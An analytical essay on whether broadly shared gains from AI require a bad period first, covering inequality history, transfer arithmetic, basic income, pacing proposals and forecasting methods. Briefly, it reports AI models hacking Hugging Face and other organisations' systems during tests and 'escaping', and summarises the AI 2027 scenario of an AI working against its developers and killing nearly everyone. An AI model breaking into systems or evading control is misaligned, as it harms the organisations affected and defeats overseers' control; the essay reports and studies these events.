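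Variance measures how widely possible outcomes spread around their average. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. The average is then 50, and the variance is 2,500. If events this century put us on one of two equally likely paths and removed a third of the variance, the chance of the good outcome would be about 79% on one path and 21% on the other. That influence would be enormous, but it would still leave much for later generations to decide.

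The estimate has little support. MacAskill gives it as his own view, without a calculation, though he does share some of the judgements behind it. He cites forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100, and he thinks AGI would more likely than not lead to explosive growth in technology and industry. In his summary, he puts the chance that AI progress starts to accelerate itself very rapidly within ten years at more than one in three. He then argues that powerful people would probably try to entrench themselves, because they always have.

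None of these judgements shows how likely an attempted lock-in is to succeed, or how much better one locked-in future would be than another. Calculating the variance would also require a common scale for the value of all possible futures, which nobody has. Someone who gave explosive growth a 5% chance could accept every mechanism on MacAskill's list and still estimate a much smaller fraction.

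## Whether broadly shared gains could come without a bad period first

A society that avoids the bad period also avoids the risk of getting stuck in it. Whether it can do so depends on whether the necessity claim is true. The most common version of that claim is that the powerful share gains, and rivals cooperate, only after a disaster. Walter Scheidel, an ancient historian at Stanford, has gathered the most evidence for a claim of this kind.

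### Scheidel's four levellers

Every major fall in inequality on record followed a violent shock, argues Scheidel (2017), in *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality*, an extract from his book *The Great Leveler*. He describes four kinds of shock:

- War reduces inequality only if it mobilises a whole society, as the two world wars did. Bombing and inflation destroyed fortunes, governments taxed the rich heavily, and the wars helped to spread the vote, trade unions and the welfare state. In Japan, according to the book, the top 1% received 19.9% of income in 1938 and 6.4% seven years later.
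- Revolution does so if it is extreme enough. Communists seized and redistributed property on a huge scale, with about as many deaths as the world wars. The French Revolution was far less bloody and reduced inequality far less.
- State collapse hurts everyone, but the rich have the most to lose, because their wealth depends on the state's protection.
- Plague kills workers and leaves land and buildings intact, so labour becomes scarce and rents fall. After the Black Death, many workers' wages doubled or tripled in western Europe, as the New Statesman (2017) reports.

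Scheidel finds no peaceful method with comparable results. Land reform has worked best when backed by violence or the threat of it, economic crises have only brief effects, and neither democracy nor growth reliably reduces inequality. Even the reductions that follow violent shocks fade. In Stanford News' *Stanford historian uncovers a grim correlation between violence and inequality*, he describes how inequality rose again once the plague had passed and the population recovered.

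This evidence is impressive, but it is about inequality, which is different from whether gains are broadly shared. A collapsing state can make a society more equal by making everyone poorer. And most people could become much better off, and keep their say in government, while the gap between them and the rich stayed the same. So even if Scheidel is right about all of history, broadly shared gains might not require a bad period first.

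His mechanisms also depend heavily on labour. Governments at war needed millions of soldiers and munitions workers, and had to offer them something in return. The plague raised wages because landlords couldn't replace the workers who died. If robots could do that work, a plague would do little to raise the survivors' wages. A disaster in an automated economy might therefore cause just as much suffering without reducing inequality.

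### Peaceful counterexamples

Hoyer (2018) argues in *Pulling a Little Optimism Out of a Very Grim Account* that Scheidel's method is a weak test of his thesis. Scheidel's book mostly collects cases in which shocks and levelling occurred together. A stricter test would also look systematically for cases in which one occurred without the other. Hoyer points to Portugal, where inequality fell dramatically during the Second World War although the country largely escaped the violence. Scheidel writes only that the reasons "remain to be explained". Inequality also fell for a time in several Latin American countries in the 1950s and 1960s, with no recent shock.

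Hoyer adds that Scheidel considers the peaceful remedies one at a time, as if each were a single event. Education, welfare spending and debt relief might achieve together, over several decades, what none of them achieves alone.

The economist Daniel Waldenström disputes how much the wars mattered. *Wealth and History* (Waldenström, 2021) reports that the richest 1% owned 50% to 70% of private wealth in Western countries around 1910 and 20% to 30% in the 1970s, and that the trends look similar in countries that stayed out of both wars. He thinks the top share fell mainly because ordinary people acquired homes and pensions. The Independent Institute reports figures from his later book that support this. Between 1910 and 2010, the wealth of the top 1% in Sweden grew 8-fold, while that of the lower 90% grew 54-fold. In Britain, the top 1% had about as much in 2010 as in 1910, while the lower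 90% had 80 times as much.

Scheidel replies that the wars and the challenge of communism also changed policy in countries that did no fighting. Sweden gives this some support, since its parliament agreed to universal suffrage in December 1918, just after revolution had broken out in Germany. But if a neutral country's reforms count as the result of someone else's war, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the thesis. Even on Scheidel's reading, Sweden got its reforms without going through the disaster itself. This shows that a disaster at home is not strictly necessary for a single country to reform, but it leaves open whether the world as a whole could do so without any disaster to learn from.

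Norway's oil fund is a different kind of counterexample, because Norwegians kept new wealth from concentrating and so never had to take it back. Norway claimed the rights to its continental shelf in 1963, six years before anyone found a large oilfield there. When the money came, the state owned much of the industry and taxed its profits at rates that now reach 78%. Parliament set up the fund in 1990, and since 2001 a rule has limited government spending from it to roughly its expected real return, now estimated at 3% a year. By late 2025 the fund held about $2 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian.

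Someone who agrees with Scheidel could answer that Norway's egalitarian politics owed something to the German occupation. That may be so, but nobody had to suffer in the 1990s for the fund to exist. A more important problem with the comparison is that AI, unlike an oilfield, can move to a country with lower taxes.

### What the incidents of 2026 led to

A milder version of the claim that a bad period must come first requires only a crisis. Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues in an article excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026) that the powerful grant social contracts only under pressure. He therefore expects the AI companies' own plans for sharing the gains to fail. He hypothesizes that a real backlash will come once unemployment has risen by two percentage points and the public blames AI. An ordinary recession can raise unemployment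 that much, so Hall's trigger is far less severe than a catastrophe like the Black Death.

The past year is a partial test of how much harm it takes to make governments act. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The Indian Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies briefed the European Commission before making the incidents public.

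The Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI for more information in October and plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act applies, because it exempts research. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, so the hacks gave regulators a reason to use a law they already had.

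Britain's response is more ambitious but less binding. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that the public can trust to do good. Burnham cited a warning from the government's AI Security Institute. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he also pointed to signs that attackers had used AI against the benefits ministry, which had to take some services offline.

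The G20 would not sign until November 2027, and its earlier AI principles, from 2019, were non-binding. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, finds it encouraging that 71 official G20 documents never describe AI as a race, but governments can still race to develop AI when their diplomats' communiqués don't mention it. Donald Trump, whose signature would matter most, wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

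In the United States, Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would expand unemployment benefits, job retraining and workforce programmes. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Erik Brynjolfsson welcomed the bill, according to R Street Institute's *Licensing the future* (2026), which opposes it. But Congress is slow, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

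So governments reacted to harm that fell far short of a catastrophe. But the European and British measures aim to keep AI under control. Only Kelly's bill deals with people's incomes, and it addresses lost jobs, not rogue agents. A government can get very good at preventing hacks by AI and still let most of the income go to a few shareholders.

### What compensation would cost

In a hypothetical country, AI raises output from 100 to 150 while the labour share falls from 60% to 30%. Workers' income drops from 60 to 45, and capital owners' income rises from 40 to 105.

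| | Workers | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 |
| After AI, no transfer | 45 | 105 |
| After AI, transfer of 15 | 60 | 90 |
| After AI, transfer of 45 | 90 | 60 |

A transfer of 15, or 14% of capital income, restores what the workers had and leaves the owners with 90, more than twice what they started with. A transfer of 45, or 43% of capital income, makes both groups 50% richer than before.

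Taxes also cause some waste. If that waste is half the square of the tax rate, as in the earlier example about the vote, the smaller transfer needs a tax of 15.5%, only slightly more than it would need without the waste. The larger one needs a tax of 62%, which leaves the owners with slightly less than the 40 they had before AI. Making sure that workers don't lose is therefore cheap, but giving them an equal part of the growth could be very expensive.

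The country can easily afford the smaller transfer, but making the owners pay for it is politically difficult. The money also has to reach the people who lost their income, since the total can recover while call-centre workers get nothing. The calculation holds only if the country can tax the 105. If the owners live abroad and book their profits there, the government may have very little to redistribute.

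### Cheap AI and markets

Some technologists expect the gains to spread mainly because AI makes things cheap. In an essay for Time, Vinod Khosla predicts that AI will be able to do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs within 25 years. Every child could have a nearly free tutor and every patient a nearly free doctor, and a billion two-legged robots could take over the worst jobs. Musk's prediction that money will stop mattering is a stronger version of the same idea.

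Falling prices could spare people a bad period if they fell at least as fast as people's incomes. AI suppliers would have to keep competing, and the things AI can't make cheap, such as land in a good location, would have to remain a small part of what people need. Even then, lower prices wouldn't help anyone left with no income or savings.

Khosla and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, are two of the best-known optimists about abundance, but both seem to know this, and neither relies on markets alone. Khosla writes that capitalism operates "by the permission of democracy", and he wants income redistribution and "transition funds" like Norway's. If annual growth rose from 2% to 5%, as he suggests it might, output after ten years would be about a third larger than otherwise, which would pay for a lot. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed that large American companies hand over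 shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year to a fund for all adult citizens, alongside a similar tax on private land.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society will have time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because people have to learn new habits and organisations have to change their structure and rules. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because they first had to redesign their buildings and workflows around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, and they expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work.

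The rapid progress of 2026 doesn't refute this, because a model can prove the Riemann hypothesis while an insurance company still takes three years to change its claims system. But some of their predictions about capability look doubtful. They expected that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that AI beats champion debaters, though on policy questions rather than at getting people to act against their own interests.

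The comparison with electricity is weakest where AI can do the adapting itself. An agent that uses the same email and software as a human employee doesn't need a new building, and a new firm built around such agents can undercut an old one that is slow to change. Slow adoption can still hurt workers. The power loom took about 20 years to spread, which was too fast for handloom weavers to adjust.

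### AI that assists workers

Acemoglu and Johnson think people can choose what kind of AI to build. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue for tools that make workers more useful, such as one that helps an electrician diagnose a rare fault. They want governments to fund research on such tools, give workers more say, and stop favouring machines over workers in the tax system.

Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. Suppose a worker would do a task for $80 and software would do it for $90. With a 28% tax on the worker and a 5% tax on the software, the worker costs the employer $102.40 and the software costs $94.50, so the employer automates the task even though the worker is cheaper before tax. Equal taxes would prevent this kind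 of automation, which harms workers and brings society no gain.

But they wouldn't help a worker whom the software can undercut at any tax rate. Steering works only as long as a person with AI does better than AI alone. In chess, this lasted for some years after computers had beaten the world champion, until the programs became so strong that a human partner had little to add. AGI would by definition bring most office work to the same point. It may also be hard to tell AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them, since software that helps a junior lawyer this year can collect the data used to replace them next year.

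### Sharing agreed in advance

Governments and companies could decide now how to share gains that may come later. A public fund could buy shares in AI companies, so that citizens own some of the capital. In an essay summarised in Yeniçağ's *Anthropic'in üst düzey yöneticisinden kritik yapay zeka çağrısı*, Amodei suggests wage insurance, training grants and incentives for employers to avoid layoffs. For the longer term, he suggests basic income or a capital account for everyone.

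*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a commitment to give away part of any profits above a threshold, such as 1% of world output. That is more than $1 trillion a year, several times what any company has ever earned, so making the commitment today costs almost nothing.

Taxes on capital are the more familiar method. In The Nation's *AI for the People*, Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, proposes raising $4.7 trillion from billionaires and $2 trillion from corporations. Together, these taxes would pay for about two years of a basic income of $1,000 a month for every American adult, which would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or a tenth of national output.

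Trials suggest that a basic income doesn't make people idle. OpenResearch, a nonprofit Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), by Eva Vivalt and colleagues, reports that those who got $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than those who got $50. *Universal Basic Income* (2023), by Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues, covers Kenyan villages where every adult received about 75 cents a day. It found that people there did not work less overall, though many left paid jobs to run their own small businesses.

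These results are useful for the next few years, but they are weak evidence about life after AGI. The recipients could still find work, and there were too few of them to affect national prices or politics. Above all, a donor had already set aside the money. The hard part of a basic income in an automated economy is keeping the payments going, and no trial has tested that. Alaska pays its residents a dividend from its oil wealth, and in 2016 the governor cut it by about half because the budget was in deficit.

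Kaushik Basu, a former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, argues in Mint that a basic income would not be enough, since a tiny elite could still control AI and through it everyone else. He suggests a "universal basic share", which would limit how much of the world's wealth any person or small group can hold. The limit would address power as well as income, but someone would have to enforce it against the people best able to resist.

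### Pacing AI development

All of these measures take time to set up, and slower AI progress would allow more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He argues that AI has begun to help build its successors, and that the Hugging Face hack is a warning of what a more capable system might do.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Dario Amodei's plan. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek a deal with authoritarian states. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are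 Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman agreed to admit the evaluators and that Musk replied "Dario is right".

In November, Amodei followed this with five principles for legislation. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Suppose a company normally takes 90 days to get from one model to the next, and the wait adds to this in full. The voluntary wait would then have little effect, reducing the number of new models in two years from about eight to seven, but the legal requirement would reduce it substantially, to four or five.

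Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but asks why its winner should set the pace. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to go public when Amodei wrote his first essay. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution would be enough even if every company adopted Anthropic's standards. Khosla, by contrast, objects that losing the race to China is the greater danger.

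In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill says he thinks most leaders, including China's, would want to avoid an economy that doubles every six months, because they could lose power. Rival countries that can detect each other's cheating could slow down together in small steps, for example by limiting how many power stations each builds a year. A country with a long lead could instead slow down alone, but relying on one country makes it easier for that country to dominate the others.

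Slower progress could also give displaced workers more time to retrain. But it would not by itself spread the gains, and companies could keep replacing staff with existing models.

### Bargaining before anyone has won

An agreement to share the gains from AI may be easiest to reach while nobody knows who will need a share. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that the United States and China could each promise that, if it builds superintelligence first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them.

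This holds only if a side values each extra unit of wealth less as it gets richer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each side has 1 unit now, the winner of the race will get 1,000, and the loser will keep 1. Suppose also that each side values every tenfold increase equally. The table shows the smallest guaranteed amount that a side would accept instead of racing.

| Chance of winning | Smallest acceptable amount |
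|---|---|
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 32 |
| 80% | 251 |
| 99% | 933 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

If the two sides' chances of winning are 80% and 20%, together they need only 255 of the 1,000 units, so there are many deals both would accept. Once the winner is certain, no such deal exists. Overconfidence on both sides may rule out a deal even earlier. If each side believes it has a 90% chance, each demands about 501 units, and their combined demands slightly exceed the total. Leaders who care more about dominance than wealth may refuse to share whatever the odds.

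The same holds within a country. Almost every American might now support rules to stop a tiny group from seizing the government, but those who come to expect great power from AI will have a reason to oppose them.

A deal to share the gains also has to hold after one party has won and no longer needs it. OpenAI has already changed such a promise as the stakes rose. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to its nonprofit parent. In 2025, when the company was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, it replaced the caps with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of them. The nonprofit's stake is worth a great deal, but the caps were meant for this kind of success, which also made them inconvenient to keep.

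Shares that a public fund already holds are safer than a promise of future profits, because the winner would have to confiscate the shares. MacAskill also points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential steps in making AI chips. They could use that control to demand a say in decisions while the leading country still depends on them.

If Hall is right that people fight for a new social contract only once they have begun to lose, they will demand little while the winners are still unknown. The best time for a deal may therefore be a short period when job losses are already visible but it is still unclear who will win.

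### Viatopia and the long reflection

Even a fair deal would leave open what kind of society to aim for. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill argues against choosing a final destination, because past utopias, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, often look dystopian to later readers. He also rejects fixing the most urgent problem and then the next, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. Superintelligence, he argues, would bring many huge problems at once, and people would need a way to decide which to deal with first.

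His alternative is viatopia, a society well placed to work out where to go. It would have things useful for whatever people turn out to want, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many possible futures open and help people come to accept better arguments over time. He compares it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before choosing a direction.

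The long reflection, an earlier idea of MacAskill's and Toby Ord's, is one version of this. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take as long as it needed to debate what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. In *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), Robin Hanson argues that holding back major change for so long would take a powerful world government, which might never let the period end. MacAskill's newer proposal, viatopia, avoids part of this objection because it does not require everyone to stop and wait. He also wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them, as Thomas Jefferson once proposed for every constitution, but this would restrain a government only if someone else could force it to obey the expiry dates.

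Another objection is that viatopia is too vague to guide anyone. A piecemeal reformer also wants peace, knowledge and fewer catastrophes, and the two approaches differ only when these goals conflict, as when developing AI faster would cure diseases sooner but leave less time to make it safe. MacAskill's list, which he admits is provisional, also includes material abundance but leaves out how people would share it. A society could be rich, peaceful and open to argument while most of its members lived on whatever the owners of AI chose to give them.

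## How to assess such scenarios under deep uncertainty

Governments don't know which future they are preparing for, but they still have to choose between sharing the gains from AI early, slowing its development and pressing ahead. Forecasts of AI's abilities have a short and uneven record, and forecasts of its effects on whole societies have almost none, so they aren't good enough for governments to prepare only for the most likely future.

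### How far to trust the forecasts

In early 2026, the research organisation RAND reviewed attempts to predict when AGI will arrive. The review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), found that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. In 2022, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later, the median estimate was 2047.

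The review rates the direction of this movement as a robust signal, along with trends in computing power and investment. It gives a low rating to specific dates and forecasts of economic effects. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on AGI, because AGI has not arrived. In an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed. The wording of the question also strongly affects the answers. When respondents to the 2023 survey were asked about the "full automation of labor" instead, their median answer was 2116, 69 years later.

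The ratings are the RAND team's own judgement. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers directed and checked them.

Forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, show how quickly careful estimates can change. When the group published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo expected AGI around 2027. By the end of that year, he expected it around 2030. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median date for AI that can replace human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had hardly changed. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless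 companies or governments deliberately slow things down.

Their main reason was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

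A surprise like this could mean that the model was wrong or that the measurement was. Suppose a speed-up has a 4% chance of being real before anyone measures it. Suppose also that METR's method would find it 80% of the time if it were real, and 10% of the time if it weren't. The chance that it is real, given that METR found it, is then

(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%.

The two error rates are invented, and Lifland and colleagues had other evidence, so they may be right to put the chance much higher. But outsiders can't easily check whether they are. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, and that on a similar measure OpenAI found only a small speed-up in its own work. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%.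 He adds that a good plan has to work whether or not such AI arrives that early.

### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed people about the consequences of AI progress as well as when AI will advance. According to beSpacific's summary, the respondents were 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, reports that the economists gave a 47% chance to moderate AI progress by 2030 and 14% to rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists what the economists expect for the United States if progress is rapid.

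| | 2025 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth per year | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 59% | 55% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

According to the working paper (2026), AI would cause about half of the fall in the second row, or around 10 million jobs.

This country is more unequal, but not clearly dystopian. If total wealth grew by 3.5% a year for 25 years, it would be about 2.4 times as large. The poorer nine-tenths would own about 64% more than before, even though their share would fall from 28.8% to 20%. An average like this doesn't show how people who lost their jobs fared, or who has political power. Still, even when economists assume very fast progress, their median forecast is far milder than Gawdat's.

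Experts' forecasts could be badly wrong, because no economy has ever contained highly capable AI. The working paper traces the experts' disagreements mainly to different beliefs about how such AI would affect the economy. If that is right, knowing when AGI will arrive would still leave much of the argument about dystopia unresolved.

### Scoring a date and scoring a society

In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. Alpöge, working with Claude, proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, 14 years before that deadline. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

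Forecasters often score such answers by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the result, so lower scores are better. If the event happened, the result counts as 1, and the optimists get (1 − 0.81)² = 0.04 while the sceptics get (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. A good score on one question could be luck, but after a few hundred we would know whom to trust on questions of this kind.

Nobody could score Gawdat's forecast this way. Judges would first have to agree on which country to assess, how far incomes or freedoms must fall, and what would have happened without AI. They would also have to wait until the 2040s to see whether the good period followed. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have some of the same problems, but a forecasting platform can at least replace "AGI" with a list of pass-or-fail tests.

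Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people often treat as one: an AI system first gains an ability, firms use it widely, and society measurably changes. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

The sequence claim is also hard to test because it compares the chance of broadly shared gains after a dystopian period with the chance without one. The world will either go through such a period or not, so at most one of these forecasts can be tested, and only on a single case. Skill at short-term forecasting may not help much. In a tournament on existential risk, expert forecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion.

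### Futures without probabilities

Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI the same way, by asking which futures are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for. A scenario in this sense describes a possible future that planners can use without giving it a probability.

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight futures for world politics. A central question is whether few or many actors control the development of AGI. The futures are mostly about power between states, so they bear only indirectly on a dystopian period. A country could become the most powerful in the world while most of its citizens lost income and influence.

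*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, starts with 25 factors that could shape AI's development. It builds five scenarios mainly around two of them: whether AI automates AI research and speeds it up, and whether one actor or several lead. Each scenario has two endings.

In the scenario called "Plateau", progress slows and the leading company bets on one last enormous training run. If the run disappoints, investors pull out, but people get time to adapt and AI becomes a cheap, ordinary tool. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks destroys trust in digital news. The technical failure therefore leads to the better society, without any period of mass misery. Progress was supposed to level off by late 2026 in this scenario, but it did not. That counts against this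 path to a mild outcome, though slower progress could still come later.

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three others, tells one story month by month and then splits it into two endings. By late 2027, a fictional American company has an AI that does most of its research, and staff find signs that this AI is working against them. A small committee must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using the AI, and its successor manages a booming economy for a few years before killing nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee switches to systems that people can understand better. Humans keep control and material goods become abundant, but a handful of people hold alarming power.

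In the race ending, the good years come first and the catastrophe follows, which reverses Gawdat's order. Someone living in that scenario's 2029 would have good reason to think society had skipped the bad period.

Exercises can show how people would respond to a scenario. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a two-hour game four times in which participants played senior American officials during a huge cyberattack. The players chose incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. The game can't show how likely such an attack is, but it showed that officials would need a fast way to identify the culprit, which they could start building now.

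### Why a detailed story feels likely

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) describes a study in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters at a 1982 conference about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended, and its estimate was higher. But the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, since every future with both events includes the suspension. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine, and the forecasters mistook that for evidence that it would happen.

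Adding detail to a story can only make it less likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Gawdat's story needs job losses, then owners who refuse to share, then leaders who hand over control, then a kind AI. Each step may seem reasonable to someone who has accepted the previous ones.

A reader can reject nearly every detail of *AI 2027* and still take its ending seriously. Many other stories could end the same way, and the probability of that ending is the sum of the probabilities of every path that leads to it. The details are useful because they expose assumptions that a vaguer forecast would hide.

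### Forecasts that change what they describe

In 1965, the engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. Chip makers then used the trend as a target, since any firm that fell behind would lose to its rivals. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted by Sarma and colleagues). Forecasts of AGI may also be self-fulfilling when they attract money and talent to AI companies.

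Warnings can also reduce the risk they predict. Suppose a bad period has an 80% chance of happening if nobody predicts it, and people respond to every 10 percentage points of predicted risk by removing 5 points of actual risk. A published forecast of 80% would then be wrong, because it would lower the actual chance to 40%. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is about 53%, because 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.53 ≈ 0.53.

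If a forecaster warns of a dystopian period that never comes, critics will call the warning foolish, and it will be hard to prove that it helped. The record of a forecaster who influences governments is therefore harder to judge than that of one everybody ignores.

### Robust decision making

Britain's risk register ranked an influenza pandemic as the top risk from 2008 to 2020. The country prepared for influenza, then faced a coronavirus that spread through people without symptoms. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue against ranking threats by likelihood and preparing for the top few. It favours robust decision making, a method RAND researchers developed in the early 2000s for finding policies that do acceptably well across many futures, even if another policy would be better in the most likely one.

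The analyst starts with a list of policies and a measure of success. Suppose a country produces 100 before AI, with 60 going to workers, and promises that workers as a group will never get less than 60. It expects their share of output to fall to 30%. The first policy on its list is a 30% tax on profits, with all the money going to workers.

Next, the analyst runs the policy through many futures. Here, two things are uncertain: output after AI, Y, and the fraction of profits, m, that owners move abroad out of the government's reach. Workers receive

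0.3Y + 0.3 × 0.7Y × (1 − m).

The third step is to find the conditions under which the policy fails. With output at 150, the promise holds until 52% of profits have left. With output at 120, it fails once 5% have left, and with output at 110 it fails even if none leave. So the tax is a poor safeguard if AI replaces workers without adding much to production, which is the "so-so" automation that worries Acemoglu and Restrepo.

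The analyst then revises the policy and repeats the test. Suppose a public fund already owns a fifth of all capital and pays all its income to workers, while the tax applies to the rest. The table shows how much of the taxable profit could leave before the promise failed.

| Output after AI | Tax alone | Tax and fund |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | Fails in any case | 37% |
| 120 | 5% | 64% |
| 150 | 52% | Never fails |

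The revised policy does much better, though the example leaves out what the fund cost. In a real study, a computer would vary dozens of factors, produce thousands of futures, and search for simple rules that describe most of the failures.

The last step is to set signposts, which are observable signs that a policy is approaching the conditions in which it fails. In the example, the remaining danger is low growth with more than 37% of taxable profits abroad. If a tax treaty takes three years to negotiate and the fraction abroad rises by 4 points a year, the government must start negotiating when that fraction reaches 25%. The signpost should therefore be set at 25%, because one at 37% would identify the danger too late for a treaty to prevent it.

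Sarma and colleagues suggest two signposts for AI itself: systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. METR measured 27 hours for the best public models, which is less than one working week. But Sarma and colleagues warn against relying on tripwires. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were supposed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. They think job programmes need not pay out until job losses are visible, but that governments need years to build them first.

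Mengesha and colleagues tested part of the method on AI emergencies. For each of four dangers (concentrated power, loss of control, biological attacks and cyberattacks), they combined three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the harm was intended, to produce eight types of scenario. They then rated the capabilities a government would need in each. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every decision rule except one, which counted only actions decisive enough to stop a crisis. Under that rule, containing AI systems already in use ranked first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4%.

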